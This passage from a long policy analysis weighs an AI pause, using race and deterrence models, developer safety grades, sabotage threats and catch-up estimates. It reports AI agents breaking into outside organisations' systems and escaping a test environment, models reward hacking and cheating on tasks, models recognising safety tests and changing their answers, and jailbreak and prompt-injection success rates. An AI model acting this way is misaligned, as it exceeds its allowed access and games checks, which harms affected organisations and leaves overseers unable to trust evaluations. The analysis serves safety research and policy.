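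The fall from 80 to 29 percent comes mostly from the assumption that safety research is productive. The AI Futures Project guessed that close supervision by outside risk assessors could cut the 75 percent to about 40 while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause, with safety work continuing at its ordinary rate, would produce the same cut. If the leader also moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety, a 12-month pause reduces all later hazard to about a ninth.

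In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the leader has little room for error. It has to keep its risk near 1 percent a month and finish no more than 12 months late. By the end of the takeoff, the hazard without any protection would be about 57 times the limit, so safety knowledge has to halve it almost six times. That takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, even with all computing power devoted to safety research at the assumed productivity. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and no division of computing power could meet both conditions. Since nobody has measured that productivity, a government can't know whether its lead is long enough to cover the delay that safety requires.

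The model may also understate the follower's strength. The two figures from the AI Futures Project, a lag of about six months and a catch-up time of a year, can both hold only if the follower does research at about 13 percent of the leader's speed, which is what the leader could manage with about 2 percent of its computing power. Parrack puts the American advantage over China in computing power for AI at about nine times. In Gan's model, quadrupling research computing power doubles the speed of research, so a follower with a ninth (11 percent) of the leader's computing power would move at a third of its speed if it used its chips equally well. Gan also tried faster followers, keeping the six-month lag. One that moved at 27 percent of the leader's speed caught up in 9.1 months, and one at 42 percent caught up in 7.6. Against followers like these, a leader that paused for a year would fall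 behind three or four months before the pause ended.

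## Whether the risk of losing control depends on who builds first

The calculation needs separate risks of catastrophe for the leader and the follower, and Gan assumed that the follower learns about safety half as fast. The two risks could differ because one developer tests its models more thoroughly and stops when something goes wrong. They could also differ because a developer with a rival close behind may take chances that it would otherwise avoid. But all developers draw on much the same alignment science, so even the most careful company is limited to the methods that exist.

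Only a difference in safety standards gives a reason to prefer that a particular country build first. Competitive pressure affects anyone in a close race, and a gap in alignment science endangers everyone who builds. The equal-catastrophe argument depends on the claim that nearly all the danger comes from that gap, so evidence that the leader's safety standards matter a great deal would count against the argument.

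### What developers publish

The broadest comparison of standards is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. The institute averaged their grades on the US scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The two areas most relevant here are "current harms", which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, and "existential safety", which covers research and plans for controlling systems that match or exceed humans.

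| Company | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

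The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one letter grade. The American companies differ among themselves by twice as much, and xAI ranks below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Those two Chinese companies also score higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, the area that relies most on outside tests and public incidents. On existential safety, no company scores above a D+. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". They ranked those three above the rest for their research record and support for outside researchers.

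Much of the index measures disclosure. The institute admits that it has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that is merely secretive, and that it can't check what companies claim. All five American companies, but none of the three Chinese ones, have published a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Promises to publish one are a poor substitute, since twenty companies worldwide had made that promise by 2025, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks.

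The research firm SemiAnalysis also looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found results specific to the model for 31 of them, and the company had published those results by launch day for only nine, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests in private, and SemiAnalysis didn't count American releases in the same way. It also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model along with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers, which is more relevant to loss of control than the overall count.

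Chinese companies may publish less partly because the state decides more. Many of China's safeguards are government rules, while American ones are voluntary commitments, as Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* points out. But SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to test how dangerous a frontier model is. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes did not seem set up to do that testing either (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Independent safety groups in China have "basically no money" because the rules on philanthropy make them hard to fund, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*.

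Official opinion in China may be shifting toward greater concern about loss of control. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to issue #24 of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter also reports that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was itself warning about loss of control.

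### Safeguards against misuse

Direct tests of the models show a large difference in how easily they can be misused. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, a test Anthropic cites in its case for an American lead. When testers used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, the DeepSeek models gave harmful help in 95 to 100 percent of cases and the American models in 5 to 12 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST also found that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack when they worked as agents.

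Part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI, so it is not a neutral judge. But *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports a similar result for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without changes.

American safeguards are better but still flawed. The British government's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released within six months of it, so safeguards can differ greatly between models.

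In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model helped with hacking tasks without refusing, but it was much worse at them than the leading American models. It scored 32 percent against their 76 percent on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. It never gained full control of a target, while the American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, not their safeguards.

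Some of the national difference is a difference between open and closed models. Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3, and users who run a model on their own machines can leave out the filters that a company puts around a closed one. An American open model can do just as badly. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The worst result came from an open model by Nvidia, against which the attacks succeeded 94 percent of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

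### The breakouts of 2026

The clearest failures of control have come from the companies with the best safety grades. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, using stolen credentials and software vulnerabilities to reach part of its production systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". The guardrails on American models hindered the company's attempt to analyse the attack, so it used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

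At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top two places in the index, but their higher standards did not keep their agents within the limits the companies had set.

Nobody has reported a comparable breach by a Chinese model. Kimi K3 escaped a British test environment, according to the American security firm Frontier Security, but did not try to attack other companies (The Straits Times, *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*). According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Chinese technical papers describe agents that exploited network access they already had and sometimes crashed internal systems, but none that broke into someone else's systems.

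This is more likely to be because Chinese models are worse at hacking, as the Kimi K3 test showed, or because outsiders might not hear about a breach, than because Chinese developers control their agents better. Chinese law requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American law has no comprehensive disclosure rule either, so OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose to make their incidents public. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on Beijing's handling of Covid-19, that China would close itself off after a major incident instead of sharing what happened. Governments would therefore learn more from American near-misses.

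OpenAI and Anthropic then paused training until they had better safeguards, which is the best evidence that the leader's identity could matter. Other things being equal, a developer that stops after a warning is safer than one that carries on. OpenAI has also said it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, as thezvi reports in *AI #197*.

But both companies stopped only after their agents had reached other people's systems, and with a more capable system they might not get the chance to stop. The pauses were also short enough that the companies lost little ground to rivals. Nobody has yet seen what either company would do if stopping let a rival overtake it, and no Chinese developer has publicly faced the same choice.

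### What every builder still lacks

The Hugging Face breach came largely from reward hacking, a flaw that models everywhere share. A model reward hacks when it finds a way to score well on a task without doing it as its developers intended. Colville reports that OpenAI named this as a main reason its agents broke out. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, so the training can reward cheating as readily as honest work. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June that "reward hacking is not a bug that can be patched", because they think it is inevitable when training keeps pushing a model towards an imperfect goal.

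MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI grading system that, during training, gave slightly higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention the creatures, OpenAI trained new models on those models' answers, and several models ended up fixated on them. In a test that MIRI also cites, a model cheated 80 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the time when the testers asked it to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

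Developers can reduce this behaviour, though. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of attempts and Anthropic's latest models in 4.1 percent. Z.ai's and Moonshot's models were among the worst, but two American competitors also did badly, with xAI's Grok 4.7 cheating in 51 percent of attempts and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 63 percent. This is the most direct comparison of control so far, and OpenAI and Anthropic did much better in it than the other developers.

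A low rate in 25 test scenarios might not carry over to a system that can recognise tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an experiment by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, that measured whether models recognised the test and changed their answers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on this measure, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent. A developer's good safety scores may therefore reflect a safer model or one that is better at passing tests.

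Concordia AI's monitoring project, introduced in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers in several countries. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That is roughly what one would expect if companies know how to build better filters but nobody knows how to give a model the right goals.

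Alignment research also spreads between countries when researchers publish it. Chinese groups were producing nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in early 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). If someone published a method that worked, a developer that was behind could use it too, provided that developer was willing to spend the time and computing power.

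### How a close race changes what developers do

A developer may lower its safety standards in a close race. The standard model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

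A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by going just below *s* − Δ. The second team would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so that is as careful as the leader can afford to be:

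leader's safety level = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead builds a safe system 60 percent of the time. If its lead shrinks to 0.3, that falls to 30 percent, even though its technology and values haven't changed. With enmity at 0.3, either lead would let it take every precaution. The slack argument for keeping a lead has the same logic, but in the formula, reducing hostility can have the same effect as increasing the lead.

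Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can make a race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster in their model for two teams with enmity set to 1. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1 | *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 8% |
| Its own and its rival's | 67% | 23% |

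A team that knows nothing about either side's strength has to plan for an average race. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and two teams that know they are nearly level push each other to cut safety. But learning about a rival can also lower the risk for teams that already know their own strength. If *μ* is 1 and enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 0 percent when teams know nothing, 56 percent when each knows only its own strength, and 42 percent when each also knows its rival's.

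*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) explains why by adding luck to the model, so that the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. Races in which a small advantage nearly guarantees victory are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners then greatly improves a team's chance of winning. Teams can take fewer risks when they learn they are far apart, but they take more when they learn they are close. Public benchmarks therefore do most harm when they show a near tie, as they would if the trailing team caught up during a pause.

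Companies do seem to respond to their rivals in this way. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI and Anthropic still paused that summer, so the written promises were a poor guide to how they would respond to a real breach.

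### Whether a pause makes the later race more dangerous

In the model, a pause raises the risk of disaster if the leader learns nothing during it. With enmity at 1, a pause that cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the risk from 40 to 70 percent. Safety research during the pause could offset this by lowering the danger at every level of precaution. To bring the risk back to 40 percent, the research would have to cut that danger by 43 percent.

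Safety research can also raise the risk of disaster. If a leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If research then removes a fifth of the danger at every level of precaution, cutting corners becomes less dangerous, so the second team is more willing to do it. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.35 to stay in front, which raises the risk to 52 percent. Further research lowers the risk again, but the risk doesn't return to 40 percent until research has removed about 43 percent of the danger in total. Gan's result that a leader gains by sharing safety work with the follower assumes that the follower doesn't respond by taking more chances.

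These numbers come from a simplified model in which one winner takes everything and every team understands the danger. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible will cut corners even with a large lead. A leader that would never trade safety for speed would be as safe after the pause as before it. A pause long enough to put the follower far ahead would again reduce the pressure to race, so the most dangerous pause in this model ends with the two sides hostile and equally capable. An agreement that kept both sides from racing afterwards would matter more than a few extra months.

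### How much the builder matters

The evidence supports a large difference between developers in the risk of misuse. In CAISI's test, the DeepSeek models gave harmful help at least eight times as often as the American models under the same kind of attack. But this concern applies to every unguarded model that reaches a dangerous level of capability, not only the first.

The evidence supports only a modest advantage for some American companies in avoiding loss of control. They publish more, two of them have models that cheat less in tests, and those two have stopped after serious failures. No study has measured whether any developer could control a system near the danger threshold, so nobody can express this advantage as a percentage.

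The value of such an advantage depends on how likely it is that the methods all builders use will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that careful management leaves a 2 percent chance of disaster and careless management leaves 20 percent, on top of the chance that those shared methods fail.

| Chance that the shared methods fail | Careful builder's total risk | Careless builder's total risk |
|---|---|---|
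| 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 50% | 51% | 60% |
| 95% | 95% | 96% |

Making sure the careful builder comes first justifies giving up some delay in the top row, but almost none in the bottom row. It also matters which company builds first, and a state that keeps its lead does not choose this. If America keeps its lead, the first builder could have Anthropic's standards or xAI's, and those two companies' grades on the index are further apart than the American and Chinese averages.

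## Power, war and deterrence

If every developer could control the systems it built, a holdout that reached advanced AI first would not destroy the world by accident. The downside of a pause would then depend on what the holdout did with its lead. At worst, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals. If a lead of a few months can produce such an advantage, a state that pauses alone risks its independence. If not, it gives up something more ordinary, such as sales, influence and a head start on cyber defence.

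### How a short lead could become decisive

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not by itself bring supremacy. Supremacy depends on the gap in capability, which can grow enormously while the lag in time stays the same. In Gan's takeoff model, when the leader starts out, a rival six months behind trails by about 6 percent of the distance in capability that the leader has to cover. When the leader finishes, the rival is still six months behind but has covered only 29 percent of that distance. The gap would be smaller if the rival could copy the leader along the way.

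*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a leading state could turn such a gap into military dominance. A state with the only superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than rivals could counter them, and might find a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. It could also interfere with its rivals' AI projects, which Arbel and Tokson consider one of the few ways to make a lead permanent.

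But a state that has a weapon design still has to build the weapon. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the first developer gets a decisive military advantage only if AI causes a very fast or sudden jump in military power. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level. If the benefits came mainly from spreading AI through an economy, the state with the best models would not necessarily end up the strongest.

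A nuclear-armed rival is also hard to disarm. It can keep its command systems off outside networks, and Delaney expects that even an ingenious attack on its missiles would miss some, perhaps leaving the rival dozens of warheads to retaliate with. He therefore distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly get its way in any conflict, but only a state with an overwhelming advantage could do so while losing almost nothing. A government that could defeat China but might lose several cities doing so could well decide to leave China alone.

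If a follower can still steal the leader's models while AI is improving itself, the gap may stay too small for anyone to dominate. But stolen models are less useful to a country with few chips, so theft might not be enough to keep China competitive.

But states will act on what they expect, even if these doubts are right. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.

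### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand the stakes and put their own survival first. They don't try to settle whether the first is true, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

If winning the AI race would let one state neutralise every other state's nuclear deterrent, its rivals would see its AI project as a threat to their existence. They might try to stop it with cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

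Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for one that needs huge data centres and so much electricity. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a close race, in which nobody has the spare months that a leader was supposed to spend on safety.

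The long lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want would also give China its strongest reason to attack. Better security can have the same effect. As long as China can steal American research, it can keep up without using force. Measures against theft lengthen the lead and the time available for a pause, but they also remove a rival's least violent way to respond.

On these assumptions, a visible pause by the leader should make an attack less likely, because the follower can catch up without attacking. If the follower then overtook the paused state and kept advancing, the paused state would be the one with a motive to attack.

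Loss of control would be more likely and more damaging in a world where racing makes sense. A system that could overpower every army would threaten its developers if it escaped their control. It would probably also have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of other AI systems, which would leave developers little time to adapt their methods for controlling it.

Even a controlled system could endanger the country that built it. The few people giving it orders, perhaps one company or a handful of officials, would have the same superiority over the rest of the United States as over China, which would make a coup far easier. Aschenbrenner wants America to win to ensure the survival of societies that can correct their mistakes. Katzke and Futerman answer that a system built quickly and in secret could end such a society at home. If they are right, *VL*, the value of the leader's own success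 in the earlier calculation, may be lower than supporters of a race assume.

One paper concludes that the contest is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma: each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. In the paper's example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine, so even fairly poor inspection could support an agreement.

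But this result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would have to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 11, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman's reasons for thinking that a lone racer gains little, such as the risks of losing control and of tyranny at home, will not persuade a government that trusts its own engineers and institutions.

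Their argument also gives little support to a unilateral pause. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build the system.

### Threatening sabotage

A state that doesn't trust an agreement could threaten to sabotage its rivals' AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and since every state expects this, none should try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. MAIM instead threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend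 on proving who was responsible for an attack.

A pausing state could rely less on its lead over a holdout if it could sabotage the holdout's AI project before completion. The MIRI draft agreement also allows sabotage and military force as last resorts, but a coalition would use them to enforce a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that feels threatened can act on its own.

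Delaney lists ways China might attack an American project. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to data centres. Killing researchers and missile strikes are more severe, and the most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States to burn out its electronics. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are vulnerable for now because large data centres are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best hardware are fragile.

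For MAIM to work against the United States, China would first have to expect disempowerment, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely. China would then have to act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States would have to back down instead of risking a world war. He gives each of the last two steps a 60 percent chance, so the chance of all three is about 25 percent. A state that gave up its lead and relied on sabotage alone would be taking a large risk.

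In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state loses much the same by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged. A determined state might therefore decide that it has nothing to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that doing so would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. Their reply is a better argument that MAIM would slow a determined state than that it would deter one. Slowing the holdout would still be valuable to a pausing state.

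Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only ballistic missiles could stop them, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states against hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney says people who want MAIM to work should favour remote data centres and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and interfere without killing many people. But weaker security would also make a state's models easier to steal, and theft would shorten its lead.

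It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Developers can add chips and lengthen training runs a little at a time, so a rival has no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, objects that AI might get from there to superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap at months to years. They add that a vague line can still deter, since no state has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. But Rehman and colleagues worry that a vague line also makes it easier for a state to attack too early because of bad intelligence.

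A country with no hope of keeping up has the most reason to attack, and that may describe Russia better than China. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might choose preventive war if it could no longer disrupt the leader's projects or steal its models. Even if an American pause reassured China by letting it catch up, Russia might feel just as threatened by China's project.

Others at RAND would rather reduce the stakes of the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that states race because they expect the winner to have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller would deter conflict by making AI systems and their infrastructure more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to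 threatening preventive war. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or attack, and can accept a longer pause.

### When pausing is in each side's interest

Roussel and colleagues calculate when self-interest alone would lead two states to pause. As before, the payoffs depend on the winner's advantage *W* and the cost of a catastrophe *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A state that races is faster than one that pauses, but runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The frontrunner's chance of winning rises with its capability lead, but uncertainty about how to build superintelligence reduces the effect of that lead.

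Suppose two states are level and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. If both pause, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent at the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot. Racing is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*).

This is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. But if each expects the other to race, both will still race. *C* must reach 8.9 before each state prefers to pause whatever its rival does.

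The result changes if one state is a clear frontrunner, with a 90 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Once *C* is about 1, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races, because it is still likely to win and its own system would be safe. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.7, because racing against a paused leader more than triples its chance of winning. Between those values, only the leader pauses, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.7, both pause.

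Their formulas give these values of *C* for other cases:

| | Level race: a mutual pause can hold | Level race: both pause whatever the other does | Clear frontrunner: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, lower uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), lower uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Winner takes everything, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

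Racing is less rewarding when winning brings a smaller advantage. More uncertainty has a similar effect because extra speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning. In the last row, more uncertainty also cuts the frontrunner's chance of winning from 90 to 75 percent, although its capability lead is the same.

A clear lead makes a moratorium harder to start but less dependent on trust. At the lower uncertainty, two evenly matched states that trust each other can keep a mutual pause once *C* reaches 1.6, but a laggard facing a clear frontrunner will not join until *C* reaches 3.7. At that point neither side has to trust the other, because the frontrunner would pause anyway and the laggard's best response is to pause too. Two evenly matched states need trust until *C* reaches 8.9.

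The results also depend on what governments believe. If they put the risk from racing at 1 percent instead of 15 but still expected a pause to slow them as much, the 1.6 in the table would rise to about 38. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly worry about losing control of AI, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and the Trump administration's response to the 2026 calls for a slowdown suggests otherwise.

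### Deterrence inside a pause

Once two states have agreed to pause, each may still want to advance in secret. In Gan's agreement game, which uses illustrative figures, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly while the other stays paused gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. Unlike Katzke and Futerman, Gan therefore assumes that a country gains more by cheating successfully than by cooperating.

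A country that cheats on a pause risks the other country finding out and restarting, which would turn the secret advance into an open race. This risk deters cheating only if the discovery would come in time. The leader's response window is the time a cheating follower needs to reach the level at which the leader paused, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips while they pause, so a follower that starts cheating a year later has more computing power and closes the same gap in 8.61 months. After two years it needs only 5.74 months. The observable lead hasn't changed, but the leader is less secure because it has less than half as long to react. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but more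 than a month too late a year later.

With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery within the window reaches about 32 percent. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, and faster inspection costs more. The table assumes that the leader can restart immediately.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest average time to discovery that still deters | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
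|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so after month 18.9 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they could keep the agreement until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they could never start it. If restarting took two months, they could keep the agreement only until month 10.9.

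A government that cares mainly about its lead may want better protection than this, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, and that much monitoring would cost more than either country gains by pausing.

The threat to restart must also be credible. In the example, a leader that discovers cheating restarts because its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and only 0.6 if it waits. But in Gan's takeoff model, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, but monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4.

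Judging a pause by absolute capability makes cheating harder to deter. A government that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares would consider the AI race suicidal, so it could not credibly threaten to restart it if another state cheated. It would have to threaten the secret project itself, as under both the MIRI draft and MAIM.

During a mutual pause, the leading country has time to respond if the other cheats. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too fast for an agreement to work at the baseline monitoring cost. If the two countries were equally capable, a secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead, so an agreement could work only if that country needed a large lead to dominate. The agreement would fail from the start if a six-month lead were enough, but could last until month 12.4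 if a twelve-month lead were needed.

One side's lead can also shorten the agreement. The main example assumes that each side would get half the control in an open race. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would have less to gain from either an honest pause or an open race, so it would be more tempted to cheat. The limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if the leader expected 60 percent.

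All of this assumes that the leader loses its strategic position if the follower overtakes it during the pause. But in Gan's takeoff model, an overtaken leader can still finish first, so a follower that advances in secret might gain only a temporary lead. If a government doubts that a temporary lead can be decisive, it has less reason to fear cheating and could accept a longer pause.

The two countries could also make the agreement last longer. If the follower matched the leader's safety research under inspection, cooperation would be safer and the limit would move from month 18.9 to month 25.5. They could limit new chips too. In the model, the leader's response time falls only because computing power grows, so it would stop falling if neither country added more.

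## What catch-up estimates mean under each view

In Gan's agreement game, a paused leader is safe only while a cheating follower is still catching up, which takes 12 months at first. That figure is a forecast, because no leading country has ever paused and nobody has seen how long a follower would need. Researchers can only measure how far behind the followers are while everyone keeps developing AI, and people often quote that gap as if it were the length of a safe pause.

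### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the release dates of models with similar scores on its Capabilities Index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models only on hacking, most recently in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Its American counterpart, CAISI, also tests software development, maths, science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Some of these comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones.

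| Who measured | Follower | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Earlier American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Earlier closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
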